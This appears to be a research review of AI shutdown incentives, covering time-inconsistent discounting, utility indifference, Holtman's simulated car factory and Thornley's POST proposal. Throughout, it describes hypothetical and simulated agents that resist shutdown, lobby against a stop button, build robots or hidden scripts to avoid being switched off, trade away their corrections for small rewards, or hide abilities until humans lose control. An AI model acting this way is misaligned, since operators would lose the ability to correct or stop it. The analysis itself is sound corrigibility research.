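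Pathworld cannot show whether the agent keeps to its plans, because the agent makes only one decision there. In longer tasks, the agent restarts the same hyperbola from each state it reaches. To fix this, the designer could multiply the weight on each γ by γ to the power n after n steps, then rescale the weights to sum to 1. The multiplier is the chance that an agent with survival factor γ would have lasted n steps. This reproduces S(t)/S(n) exactly and needs no new learning.

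An agent that discounted hyperbolically beat Rainbow, a strong standard agent, on 14 of 19 Atari games. But a version that learnt the same range of values and acted on only one of them, discounted exponentially, did about as well. The gain came from learning over several horizons at once, so the results are not evidence for hyperbolic discounting itself.

### What a broken plan looks like

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) used simulations to look for cases where an agent abandons its own plan. AIμ is an idealised agent that knows its environment exactly, so new information can't explain a change of plan. Working out its best plan in full usually takes too much computation, so the researchers used Monte-Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones.

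At every step the agent could take a reward of 4 or advance along a chain that gave no reward for five steps and 1,000 on the sixth. Taking the 4 sent it back to the start of the chain. Over 200 steps, always taking the 4 earned 792 and always following the chain earned 33,000. The researchers counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from the plan the agent had made one step earlier.

Exponential discounting produced no inconsistent actions for any γ from 0.1 to 1. The agent took the small reward when γ was 0.4 or less and followed the chain when it was 0.6 or more. At 0.5 it wavered between the two, probably because the search could not distinguish options of such similar value. Power discounting also produced no inconsistent actions. The agent using it took small rewards for about 100 steps, then followed the chain more and more often, and finished with a total reward of 15,412.

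The researchers also ran the agent with hyperbolic weights of 1/(1 + κt), where t is the delay and κ (kappa) has the same role as k, at values from 1 to 3. At κ = 1.8, all 200 actions were inconsistent. At every step the agent planned to take one more reward of 4 and then follow the chain, and at the next step it made the same plan again. At the other values of κ it did what it had planned. This fits the theorem, under which an inconsistent discount function must lead an agent to depart from its plans in some environment, but not necessarily in all of them.

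The settings at which these changes happened are harder to accept. A larger κ means steeper discounting, yet Lamont and colleagues report that the agent became far-sighted when κ rose above 1.8. By their formula, at κ = 1.8, starting the chain at once is worth 100, while taking a 4 first and then starting is worth 88.7, so an exact planner would start at once. At κ = 10, the values are 19.6 and 20.4, so it would procrastinate. The formula for power discounting doesn't explain the first 100 steps either, since the distant 1,000 counts as 164 even at step 1. The approximate search, or an error in the reported settings, must account for part of the behavior. The runs illustrate endless postponement well, but they don't establish when it starts.

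How much an inconsistent agent loses depends on how inconsistent it is. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the loss, measured by the agent's first weights, is at most the sum of the changes in its weights from each step to the next, plus an arbitrarily small margin. Rounding errors therefore do little harm. An exponential discounter also loses little by ignoring rewards beyond a sufficiently distant horizon. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that looks 500 steps ahead loses at most 0.65 of a possible total of about 100. If it looks only 100 steps ahead, the bound is 23, which is too high to guarantee much.

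### Planning against later selves

An agent that knows it will change its mind can take that into account when it plans. Lattimore and Hutter treat each step as a separate player in a game, with its own weights on future rewards and control over one action. The agent looks for a subgame-perfect policy, which means that after any history, no player would prefer a different action at its own step, given what the later players will do.

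In one of their examples, the agent can take 4 now or go on. If it goes on, it receives 1 and then chooses between 3 at once and 1 followed by 3. The first player gives the three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2, so taking the 4 is worth 8 to it. Going on is worth 9 if the second player chooses 1 followed by 3, but only 5 if the second player takes the 3 at once. The second player gives the two remaining steps weights of 3 and 1, so it will take the 3 at once. The first player therefore takes the 4, because it cannot rely on the second player to finish the plan it likes best.

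With this kind of planning, the agent that looks only two steps ahead no longer waits forever. If it expects to wait at step 3, it has a reason to collect at step 2, for a reward of 2/3. But collecting at odd steps is just as stable as collecting at even ones, and gives it a reward of 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a subgame-perfect policy exists under their general assumptions, though there may be several, with different rewards. They take this as another reason to choose consistent weights in the first place.

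Such policies can also be very hard to compute. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that, at each step, discounts all future rewards exponentially by a single factor, but the factor changes from step to step. At step 0, with a factor of 0.95, the agent prefers 110 at step 4 to 100 at step 3. At step 1, with a factor of 0.75, it prefers the 100. If the factor settles towards a limit at which the agent's best policy is unambiguous, the agent follows the same policy at all sufficiently late steps and can work backwards from there to its first action. Even so, deciding whether some subgame-perfect policy begins with a given action can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, whereas the time needed to find the best policy under a constant factor grows only polynomially.

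A designer who knows only the discount factors may also be surprised by what the agent does. In another of their examples, a player with a factor of 0.1 would stay put if it controlled the whole future, and later players with a factor of 0.8 would move to a second state. The first player anticipates their move and goes to a third state, which an agent using either factor throughout would not choose.

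### Would a capable AI stay inconsistent?

In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy argue that a rational AGI may well have such preferences. Economists call an agent rational if its preferences are complete and coherent at any one moment and it acts on them. This definition doesn't require Tuesday's preferences to agree with Monday's. For example, suppose an agent discounts rewards by 1/(1 + t), with t in days. On Monday it prefers a reward of 30 on Wednesday to one of 16 on Tuesday, because it values them at 10 and 8. On Tuesday it prefers the 16, because it now values the 30 at only 15. Since most discount functions can reverse preferences in this way, Miller and Yampolskiy conclude that a utility function that emerged unpredictably from an AGI's code would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, and that one copied from people might be.

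The point about rationality is sound, but the estimate of likelihood is weak. It is based on functions of delay, where the exponential curve is a rare example of a consistent one. If weights are fixed to dates instead, every starting curve is consistent. The number of possible functions also doesn't show which ones training tends to produce, and the paper has no experiments that test this.

An inconsistent agent that could rewrite itself would also have a reason to remove the inconsistency. In Miller and Yampolskiy's repair, the agent replaces 1/(1 + t) with 1/(1 + t + m), where t is the delay before a reward and m is the time since the rewrite. If it does so on Monday, then on Tuesday it values 16 that day at 8 and 30 on Wednesday at 10, so it waits. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem requires this rescaling. If the hyperbolic discounting came from an unknown hazard rate, the agent doesn't have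 to alter its objective, because updating on its own survival produces the same weights.

They offer six reasons why an AGI might leave the fault in place. Its makers may have blocked changes to its objective, which is plausible, since operators have good reasons to do so. It may dislike being changed, or have conflicting goals that no rewrite would reconcile. It may want to hide its abilities from people until they can no longer control it. It may be too busy seizing resources to spend a few nanoseconds on the repair, though this would hardly prevent the repair, only delay it. Relativity may leave it without a fixed measure of elapsed time. Or it may prefer to constrain its later self in other ways, such as making that self less intelligent or corrupting its information.

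Binding its later self is the most troubling of these for anyone overseeing the agent. An agent that expects to disagree with its later self has a motive to restrict what that self can do, and the same restrictions could obstruct the operators. Miller and Yampolskiy advise programmers who can choose an AGI's utility function to choose a consistent one. That advice is sound even if inconsistency is less common than they suppose.

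### Discounts that depend on what the agent does

In Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, weights depend only on dates. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* starts from seven axioms of rational planning, including a form of time consistency, and derives a discount factor that can depend on the agent's state and action. The value of an action is its reward plus γ(s, a) times the expected value of what follows. The factor can sometimes exceed 1, as long as the agent discounts in the long run.

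In the motivating example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three paths, and it can jump down but not climb. The designer values the low path at 100, the middle path at 0 and the high path at 50. Once the designer also assigns plausible values to routes that change paths, no fixed discount factor γ fits all the values. If the rewards are chosen to match five of the seven routes, the low path is worth −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order.

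A discount factor that varies with the state and action still keeps an agent's plans consistent, because it multiplies everything that follows an action by the same number and so doesn't change the ranking of later plans. Shutdown is a natural example. If the probability of shutdown at each step, h, depends on the state and action, so does the discount factor δ(1 − h). An agent with this factor keeps to its plans but still has a motive to avoid shutdown.

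### Serving people with different time preferences

An agent may also have to combine the wishes of several people who discount at different rates. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, uses two objectives, play and work, to illustrate the difficulty. Play is worth 0.5 a day with a daily discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 a day with a factor of 0.9. When the agent adds up the discounted values, endless work is worth 3.00, and one day of play followed by endless work is worth 3.20, the highest of any plan. If the agent repeats this calculation every morning, it plays every day and ends up with 1.00, the lowest of the plans considered.

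Pitis proves that this problem is general. No method of combining arbitrary objectives can be rational and time consistent, remain indifferent whenever every principal is indifferent, and keep the same weights on the objectives regardless of what has happened before. This is because only one principal has a preference between some pairs of plans, so the agent must use that principal's discount factor for those pairs. For other pairs it must use another principal's, and it cannot do both if the factors differ.

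The agent can keep to its plan by making the weights depend on the past. After each step, it multiplies each principal's weight by that principal's discount factor. Play's weight falls from 1 to 0.5 by the second day, while work's weight is 0.9. On that second morning, another day of play followed by work is worth 2.68 and immediate work is worth 2.70, so the agent works as planned. The rule requires one extra number per principal. The same rule applies when the hazard is unknown, with the agent multiplying the weight of each candidate γ by γ after every step it survives.

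This shift in weight is harmless for hazards but can seem unfair between people. The impatient principal's weight falls by 44% a step relative to the patient one's, and after ten steps it is under 0.3% of the patient one's. This is correct by the impatient principal's original preferences, because they cared little about later steps. But they may still be there at step ten, and just as impatient. Pitis notes that full consistency makes the first period's preferences decisive for all time.

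As a compromise, he proposes mixing a little of the principals' fresh weights back in at every step. In a version of the example where preferences drift towards occasional play, full consistency gives the first period 3.200, with no later play. Keeping 90% of the accumulated weights at each step gives the first period 3.105, about 3% less, but allows later preferences to influence what the agent does. After an initial fortnight of work, it plays every ten days.

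### The weight of a distant start

When weights are pinned to dates, an agent's exponential weights on current rewards shrink towards zero as it ages, while the dates near its start keep their high weights. Normally this doesn't matter, because no action can change past rewards, and the consistency theorem puts no condition on weights for past dates. It does matter if the agent thinks there is any chance of reaching those dates, as Stuart Armstrong describes in *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences*. Suppose the agent discounts by 10% a year and gives time travel a probability of 0.1%. After about 70 years, the weight on present rewards has fallen to roughly 0.1%, and searching for a way back in time becomes its best course. The agent is still consistent, because it would have wanted its later self to do this from the beginning.

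Commenters on Armstrong's post replied that 0.1% is far too high. A lower probability only postpones the conclusion, because exponential weights eventually fall below any fixed probability. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the weights fall by another hundred orders of magnitude in about 2,200 years. At 90% a second, a rate that Armstrong mentions for some proposed designs, this takes 100 seconds. Commenters also replied that an hour of research is worth only the small amount by which it improves the chance of success, which weakens the conclusion considerably.

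The same problem could arise without time travel if an agent restored from a backup doubted its step counter. With weights of 0.99^t, an agent at step 700 that thought there was a 0.1% chance it was at step 0 would give that possibility more weight than all the others combined.

Armstrong proposes continually adjusting the objective to give past dates zero or little weight, and compensating the agent for each change so that it has no reason to resist. The ratios between the weights on future dates stay the same, so the agent keeps its ordinary plans. He concedes that the agent could still build other systems to research time travel and bring resources back to the present, and suggests capping the reward available at any one time.

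Conditional-survival weighting without impatience gives every past step of an agent's run a weight of 1, the same as the present, because an agent that is running now was certainly running at those steps. The impatience factor δ makes past steps outweigh the present. At δ = 0.9, a step 70 steps ago has more than a thousand times the weight of the present one.

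## What happens if the agent plans as though it will survive?

An agent that left the chance of shutdown out of its plans would gain nothing by disabling its off-switch. The assumed-survival objective leaves it out by dropping S(t) from conditional-survival weighting. For every step t, it adds up

δᵗ × (the expected reward at step t, given that the agent is running then).

If an agent plans as though it will survive, earns 1 at every step until shutdown, and has a discount factor δ of 0.99, it values its future at 100 regardless of its chance of being shut down at each step. It would therefore give up no reward to lower that chance.

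### Paying for what shutdown takes away

An agent can plan as though it will survive even if its objective still covers the futures in which it is shut down. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a person ready to blow it up if it misbehaves. An ordinary AI that planned to misbehave would first take control of the detonator. Armstrong wanted an AI that valued being blown up as highly as carrying on, so that it wouldn't try to take control of it. Nobody could set the value of being blown up by hand without knowing how much the AI valued its plans, so Armstrong defines it by a formula.

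Let p be the probability of the explosion. For any history leading up to it, let U₁ be the average value of the futures with an explosion and U₀ the average value of those without one. Armstrong subtracts U₁ from every future with an explosion and adds U₀. The agent's expected value is then

p × (U₁ − U₁ + U₀) + (1 − p) × U₀ = U₀.

The probability p has cancelled. The agent picks whatever makes U₀ largest, which is what an agent certain of surviving would do.

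*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) applies the idea to a stream of rewards and tests it in a simulated car factory. The agent builds ten cars per time step. A petrol car earns a reward of 2 until people press a button and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. By default, people press the button at the end of step 6, but the agent can give up one car's output to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without a correction, the agent lobbied for delay at every level of influence Holtman tried, and with enough influence it kept people from pressing the button for the whole run.

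Holtman's correction is a single reward, given when the button is pressed, equal to the value of the agent's future under the old objective minus its value under the new one. In an endless run with γ at 0.9, building ten petrol cars a step would be worth 200 under the old objective, and building ten electric cars a step would be worth 100 under the new one. The correction would be 100, so the agent would get 200 whether or not the button is pressed. In the simulations, the corrected agent built petrol cars for six steps, switched to electric ones and never lobbied.

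A fixed reward set in advance would have to be exactly right to stop the agent from lobbying. When Holtman raised the reward for electric cars after the button press to 2 per car, the agent stopped lobbying. At 1.5 it lobbied to delay the press, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one.

The compensating reward must also cover what the agent loses by coming within reach of the button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that gives the agent only what it could expect once it was within reach. If that is 40 and a detour around the button is worth 45, the agent takes the detour, because the reward makes up for the button being pressed but not for the 5 the agent would lose by going near it.

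### Indifference without false beliefs

A designer could instead make the agent believe that shutdown is impossible. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls this approach "ignorance" and notes that some ordinary learning methods already have a form of it. Q-learning, for example, estimates the value of each action as though the agent will always act optimally afterwards, so it ignores that someone might change the agent's policy.

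Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, compare false beliefs with altered rewards. An agent convinced that a coin can't land heads will bet against heads at any odds. So will an agent with accurate beliefs whose total reward is fixed whenever the coin lands heads, because losing the bet doesn't change its reward. They prove that the two agents behave alike if the event is "unriggable", meaning that no policy changes its probability.

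An agent can often influence its chance of being shut down, and then a fixed reward for shutdown doesn't work. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 10 if it survives, has a 50% chance of surviving, and can give up 1 of that reward to raise the chance to 90%. An agent that plans as though it will survive compares 10 with 9 and keeps the full reward. An agent that gets a fixed reward of zero for shutdown compares 5 with 8.1 and gives up the 1. Armstrong's earlier correction avoids this because its compensating reward varies with what the agent would have earned.

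An advantage of changing the rewards is that the agent can keep accurate beliefs. *AI indifference through utility manipulation* warns that an advanced AI might work out that people had altered its beliefs, and why. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, adds that one false belief can lead to others. An agent certain that it can't be shut down might revise its understanding of physics to fit.

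Holtman cautions that the corrected agent only approximately "acts as if the button will never be pressed". The agent's model predicts the press exactly, and in unusual cases this prediction affects what the agent does.

### Investments that never pay

An agent that plans as though it will survive gives too much weight to future rewards it may not receive. In Thornley's example, Exploit or Invest, exploiting earns $1 now and nothing at the next step. Investing earns nothing now and $3 at the next step if the agent is still running. Thornley sets the chance of shutdown between the steps at 1%, so investing has an expected value of $2.97 and is the better choice even after accounting for shutdown. If the chance were 99%, that expected value would fall to $0.03, but an agent that plans as though it will survive would still invest.

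| Chance of shutdown | Objective | Exploit | Invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Conditional-survival weighting | 1 | 2.97 |
| 1% | Assumed survival | 1 | 3 |
| 99% | Conditional-survival weighting | 1 | 0.03 |
| 99% | Assumed survival | 1 | 3 |

If the agent plans as though it will survive, it never stops investing, however likely shutdown is, so 99 times out of 100 its user gets nothing when they could have had $1. With conditional-survival weighting, the agent stops investing once the chance of shutdown passes two-thirds.

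Holtman's factory agent made the same mistake. At step 6 it halted production to build a line that would double its output of petrol cars, although people were about to press the button that switched it to electric cars and it would never use the line. It also refused an upgrade that would have doubled its output of electric cars after the switch, because its plans ignored the switch and twenty electric cars earn no more than ten petrol ones.

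An agent that plans as though it will survive makes only a small error when shutdown is rare and its investments produce rewards quickly. The error is larger for an agent near the end of its service, which should be finishing its work and handing it over.

### Who looks after the off-switch?

An agent that never plans for shutdown also has no reason to keep its shutdown mechanism working. If the wire to the switch corrodes, the agent won't use any resources to replace it. Nate Soares and colleagues made this objection to utility indifference in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, and Thornley repeats it against both Armstrong's and Holtman's designs.

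Holtman replies that the objection depends partly on how one models the agent. Soares and colleagues put the reward function outside the simulated world, where nothing can damage it, while Holtman puts it inside, where the agent could rewrite it. In Holtman's model, the agent protects the instructions that govern it after the button press, as long as there is some chance of a press.

But a small reward was enough to defeat the protection. When Holtman offered the agent six extra petrol cars, about half a step's output, to delete its correction, it accepted and began to lobby. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the agent accepted only when offered about 5,000 cars. Holtman warns that too large a penalty would make an agent devote too many resources to guarding against unlikely dangers and give in to threats that are barely credible.

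The physical equipment fared worse. In one simulation, a process was going to disable electric-car production at step 10. The agent could have prevented this by building one fewer car at step 3, but it did not, and from step 10 it built nothing. Holtman fixed this by adding another large penalty, which applies whenever the agent would be unable to achieve a minimum under the objective it has after the button is pressed. With this penalty, the agent gave up the one car.

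The same penalty made the agent choose a second assembly line that would obey a stop signal over an equally expensive one that would not. Without the penalty, the agent was indifferent between them. But the penalty covers only what the post-press objective measures. Holtman's objective counts finished cars, so the penalty would not cover a line that kept making petrol engines after the press. *Human Control* (2023) identifies the same weakness in utility indifference, where the agent doesn't prepare for an instruction to shut down and may build subagents that won't obey one.

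Weakening the correction helps, but it also brings back a weak motive to lobby. When Holtman gave the agent only 90% of the correction, the agent again preferred the stoppable line, because some of its concern for what happens after the stop button is pressed had returned.

These corrections also don't cancel any separate gain from tampering. The agent disabled or pressed the button when doing so raised that step's output by 1%, and left it alone when tampering lowered output by 1%. Holtman therefore recommends making the button hard to disable. One proposal is to have the agent continue under its old objective only while it receives regular messages signed with a secret key. People can then press the button by stopping the messages, and the agent would have to steal or crack the key to prevent this.

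How much this matters depends on what people expect of the agent. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) distinguishes an agent that shuts down on request, and doesn't try to prevent the request, from a fully corrigible one, which also repairs broken safety measures. The narrower standard is reasonable when operators maintain the switch themselves, but much less reassuring when the agent maintains the computers it runs on.

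### Managing the news

The expected reward at step t, given that the agent is running, is the expected reward it actually receives at that step divided by S(t), the probability that it is running then. This creates a different problem if the agent's policy affects S(t). The agent can raise the result without earning more reward, by surviving more often when rewards are high or less often when they are low. Soares and colleagues called this "managing the news".

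Thornley adapts an example from their paper. An agent earns $1 at each of its first two steps, and a coin toss determines what the third pays. In the poor branch, the agent is certain to reach the third step but earns nothing there. In the rich branch, the third step pays $3, but the agent has only a 20% chance of reaching it. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist the agent's shutdown in the rich branch only, raising that chance to 80%.

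Without the robot, the agent reaches the third step in 60% of cases (50% in the poor branch and 10% in the rich one). A sixth of those cases pay $3, so the expected total given survival is 2 + 3/6, or 2.5. With the robot, the agent reaches the third step in 90% of cases, and four-ninths of those pay $3, so the expected total rises to 3.33. Thornley calculates the two expected totals, and the other rows follow from the same probabilities.

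| Objective | Without the robot | With the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional-survival weighting | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Assumed survival | 2.5 | 3.33 |
| Payment at shutdown for the rewards missed | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The assumed-survival agent wants the robot almost as much as the agent that openly values survival.

Once the agent learns that it is in the rich branch, however, resisting shutdown is no longer worthwhile. Suppose that at the second step in this branch, it can give up that step's $1 to raise its chance of survival from 20% to 80%. Allowing shutdown is worth $1 + $3 = $4, and resisting is worth $0 + $3 = $3, because the third step pays $3 in every case where the agent reaches it. Before the toss, survival in the rich branch was valuable because it made the poor branch a smaller share of the cases in which the agent was still running. After the toss, the agent has already ruled out the poor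 branch, so a higher chance of survival adds nothing to the value of its plan.

This makes the agent time inconsistent. Before the toss, a plan to give up the $1 and resist in the rich branch is worth 2.83, compared with 2.5 for never resisting. The agent therefore adopts that plan, then abandons it after seeing a result the plan already allowed for. The theorem on consistent discounting doesn't apply, because it requires each date to have a fixed weight. Dividing by S(t) gives a reward in one branch a weight that depends on what the agent does in the other branch.

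The choice also violates the independence axiom, a standard condition on rational preference. The axiom says that an agent that prefers X to Y must also prefer a gamble between X and a third option Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds. Let X be allowing shutdown after the good news, Y resisting it, and Z the poor branch. The agent prefers X to Y when comparing them alone, because X scores 4 and Y scores 3. But when each is combined with an even chance of Z, the agent prefers the gamble with Y, which scores 2.83, to the gamble with X, which scores 2.5. Thornley proves the violation with a similar case in which the last reward is $5.

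Someone could exploit such an agent if it doesn't foresee its change of mind. They could charge it $0.30 before the toss to bind it to resisting shutdown, then $0.90 after good news to release it. The agent would accept both offers, paying $1.20 to behave as it would have anyway. Thornley recognises that an agent might change its own preferences to avoid such losses, and that the new preferences could include resisting shutdown.

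The last row of the table suggests a solution. If the agent receives at shutdown what it would have earned by continuing in its actual branch, good news makes shutdown more valuable too, and the robot adds no value. Armstrong's and Holtman's formulas both have this property when the agent applies them to each history separately.

Armstrong also allows the agent to average over histories that it can't yet tell apart. His proof for that case assumes that the shutdown event is independent of everything before it, and he recommends triggering it by a quantum measurement. Operators' decisions aren't independent, because they respond to how things are going. If shutdown in the rich branch gives the agent only the average of the runs that survive, the values return to 2.5 and 3.33. Armstrong also prefers a quantum trigger because, if the agent becomes certain of shutdown, calculating the value of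 surviving requires dividing zero by zero. The assumed-survival objective is also undefined after any known shutdown date.

### Are commitments too expensive to matter?

Thornley, defending a proposal with the same flaw, doubts that managing the news will cause much trouble in practice, because the agent has to spend resources to bind itself, or something it controls, before the news arrives. If the robot costs $1, building it is worth 2.33 and not building it is worth 2.5, so the agent doesn't build it.

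That result depends on the chosen price. An assumed-survival agent would pay up to $0.83 for the robot. If the rich branch paid $300 instead of $3, the agent would pay up to $83, but the robot's price need not rise with the stakes. Cost therefore discourages these commitments mainly when little depends on them.

Thornley also expects the agent to choose the cheapest way of binding itself, which is likely to be conspicuous. Suppose a hidden robot costs $1, while a visible one costs $0.50 but makes immediate shutdown 99% likely. An agent that doesn't mind being shut down builds the visible one, and people can stop it. This is an advantage over an ordinary agent, which would pay for secrecy, but it only holds when secrecy costs extra. A software agent might bind itself with a short script that runs only after good news, which could be both easy to write and easy to overlook.

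Thornley argues that the most attractive commitment is often fairly harmless. The agent can arrange to shut itself down after bad news instead of resisting shutdown after good news. In the coin case, shutting down 99% of the time in the poor branch raises the assumed-survival value from 2.5 to 4.86. Adding the robot raises it only to 4.96, so even a small drawback would rule the robot out. If the agent can shut itself down only 90% of the time, the robot still adds 0.67.

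An agent that switches itself off after bad news is safer than one that resists shutdown, but it is also a poor assistant. If a repair robot's objective counted only the days on which it was still running, the robot would score better by switching itself off whenever it found a serious fault.

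## Can fixed weights on shutdown times remove the motive to resist shutdown?

An agent that plans as though it will survive doesn't prepare for early shutdown. A designer could instead have the agent add up its rewards over every possible shutdown time, giving each time a weight that the agent's actions can't change. The agent would then have a reason to prepare for an early shutdown but no reason to prevent one. Thornley reaches an objective of this kind by starting from a rule about an agent's preferences between runs.

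### Preferences only between runs of the same length

A trajectory is one complete run of the agent, from its first step to its shutdown. Under Thornley's rule, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. "Preference" here refers only to behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

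For example, a POST agent that makes money for its user always picks a ten-step run that earns $5 over a ten-step run that earns $4. But it picks at random between a ten-step run that earns $5 and a three-step run that earns $1, and it would still do so if the longer run earned $1 million.

The rule has to be this strict because a small change in reward can break an ordinary lack of preference. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proves this by comparing one short trajectory with several long ones. Suppose the agent prefers more money and would earn $1, $2, $3 and $4 in the long ones. If every lack of preference is an exact tie, the short trajectory can tie with only one of the four. If it ties with the $2 one, the agent ranks the short trajectory above the $1 one and below the $3 and $4 ones. The agent then has a reason to hasten shutdown in some situations and to delay it in others.

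People often lack a preference between two options without valuing them equally. Someone who can't decide between becoming an accountant and becoming a clown will probably still be undecided if one salary rises by a dollar. Economists call such preferences incomplete. A large enough raise would settle the question for most people, but under POST no improvement makes the agent prefer a run of one length to a run of another.

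An agent with incomplete preferences can lose money. If it prefers A to B but has no preference between either of them and C, it might trade A for C and then C for B, ending up worse off than it started. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it, but acknowledges as an open problem that an agent following such plans may gradually come to act as though it had complete preferences. One possible defense is that forming preferences between trajectories of different lengths would use up the agent's resources and gain it nothing at any length.

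### From certain outcomes to gambles

A real agent seldom knows how long it will run, so it chooses between lotteries, which assign probabilities to trajectories. Thornley calls two lotteries same-length if they give positive probability to the same set of trajectory lengths, even if those probabilities are very different. The extended rule, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Lotteries (POSL), limits the agent's preferences to such pairs.

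A designer could train POSL directly, by the same method as POST. It also follows from POST and three conditions that Thornley expects competent agents to satisfy:

- The agent never prefers one lottery to another unless it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second.
- The agent's preferences never go round in a circle.
- If the agent has any preference between lotteries whose lengths partly overlap, it has one in the clearest cases, where one option very probably gives a better outcome and never gives a worse one.

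The first condition covers lotteries that share no lengths, because POST rules out any preference between their outcomes. The other two cover lotteries whose lengths partly overlap. Suppose an agent has such a preference and faces the six options below, where the three cases are equally likely.

| Option | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short run | $3, short run | $3, short run |
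| B | $2, short run | $2, short run | $5, long run |
| C | $1, short run | $4, long run | $4, long run |
| D | $3, long run | $3, long run | $3, long run |
| E | $5, short run | $2, long run | $2, long run |
| F | $4, short run | $4, short run | $1, long run |

In two of the three cases, A and B have runs of the same length and A gives more reward. In the third, their lengths differ, so the agent has no preference there. If a two-thirds chance of a better outcome is enough for the agent to prefer one lottery to another, it prefers A to B. By the same reasoning, it prefers B to C, C to D, D to E, E to F and F to A, so its preferences form a cycle. The agent therefore can't have any preference between partly overlapping lotteries. If the agent requires a probability higher than two-thirds, a larger table gives the same result.

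Thornley argues that under POST, a competent agent can have a firm preference between resisting and allowing shutdown, rather than resisting at random. Resisting makes a long run likely and allowing shutdown makes a short one likely, but a competent agent gives every length some probability whichever action it takes. If it gave some length zero probability, no later evidence could raise that probability under Bayes' rule, and the agent would accept any bet against that length, however bad the terms. Since the same lengths are possible under both actions, the two actions are same-length lotteries, and POST allows preferences between those.

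### Why the agent allows shutdown

If a coffee-fetching robot has no preference between two identical cups, it shouldn't bribe the barista to hand it the left one. More generally, Thornley expects that if competent agents lack a preference between some outcomes, they will never give anything up to make one of them more likely. Ordinary training should also encourage this behavior, because the bribe wastes the user's money.

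Together with POSL, this rule implies Neutrality: the agent never sacrifices anything to shift probability between trajectory lengths. More exactly, the agent chooses X over Y if they are same-length lotteries and X is at least as good as Y given each length and better given at least one.

To prove this, Thornley splits each lottery into parts, one for each length. By POSL, the agent has no preference between parts of X with different lengths. Y's parts have different probabilities from X's, and at least one is worse than X's part of the same length, while none is better. By choosing Y, the agent would accept a worse part to shift probability between lengths among which it has no preference, so it chooses X.

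In Thornley's main example, an agent cares only about making paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip at the first step and has a 10% chance of reaching a second step, where it makes two more. If it resists, it makes none at the first step but has a 90% chance of reaching the second. The last row of the table gives each length, one step or two, half the weight.

| Paperclips | Allow | Resist |
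|---|---|---|
| If the run lasts one step | 1 | 0 |
| If the run lasts two steps | 3 | 2 |
| Expected total | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Total with equal fixed weights | 2 | 1 |

An agent that maximises its expected total resists shutdown, since resisting gives it 1.8 rather than 1.2. A neutral agent allows shutdown because doing so gives it one more paperclip whether the run is short or long.

This looks like a well-known mistake in reasoning, but the neutral agent doesn't make it. Thornley describes a case from the philosopher James Joyce in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether or not the windshield gets smashed, you would rather have kept the $10. It doesn't follow that you should refuse, because paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely. But that lower risk is a reason to pay only because you prefer an intact windshield. The neutral agent has no corresponding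 preference for a longer run, so a higher chance of one is no reason for it to give anything up.

Thornley needs two more assumptions to conclude that the agent never resists. The first is that, when it has more than two options, the agent never chooses one if it prefers another available option. The second is that resisting uses up resources. The agent could usually have put that time, energy or computing power towards its goals, so for almost any way of resisting there should be a way of allowing shutdown that does better at some length and no worse at the others. If resisting used no resources and brought no other benefit, the agent would have no preference between resisting and allowing shutdown, and might resist at random.

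The rule that an agent won't give up reward to shift the odds between shutdown times seems to be the weakest part of this argument. The two cups of coffee are an exact tie, so giving something up to get one rather than the other is clearly wasteful. POST relies on the agent having no preference between a short run and a long one even when one of them is improved. An agent might choose at random between short and long runs in training and still give up reward for a long one elsewhere. Only tests of trained agents can settle whether those that choose at random also refuse to give up reward for a different run length.

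### Adding up across the lengths

Neutrality doesn't determine which option to choose when one is better for short runs and another is better for long ones, as with most investments. Thornley extends it to Neutrality+, under which the agent calculates each lottery's expected utility given each possible run length, adds these up, and chooses the lottery with the largest sum. The agent ignores how likely each length is. Utility here is a number that measures how much the agent prefers one outcome to another of the same length.

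These sums require the designer to fix how much a gain on a short run counts relative to a gain on a long one. Thornley does this by training the agent to be indifferent between two gambles, each with an even chance of a one-step run and a two-step run. The first pays $1 only on the one-step run, and the second pays $1 only at the end of the two-step run. The designer also trains the agent to choose whichever gamble is improved, so that its lack of preference is an exact tie rather than a gap that could persist after a small improvement.

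To see how the proof works, suppose X is worth 0 on a one-step run and 3 on a two-step run, while Y is worth 1 on either. These are the values of investing and exploiting in Thornley's earlier example. X has the larger sum, 3 against 2, but Neutrality doesn't apply because Y is better on the one-step run.

1. Reduce X slightly, to 0 and 2.5. By Neutrality, the agent prefers X to this reduced version.
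2. Move 1.25 from the long run to the short one, which gives 1.25 and 1.25. The agent is indifferent to the move because the designer has fixed the exchange rate.
3. By Neutrality again, the agent prefers 1.25 on both runs to 1 on both runs.

The agent therefore prefers X to Y. The general proof uses many small transfers of this kind. Thornley also assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive, and that an agent indifferent between two gambles stays indifferent when each is mixed with the same third gamble. He expects competent agents to satisfy both conditions. The designer has to train the agent to satisfy POST and to adopt the exchange rates.

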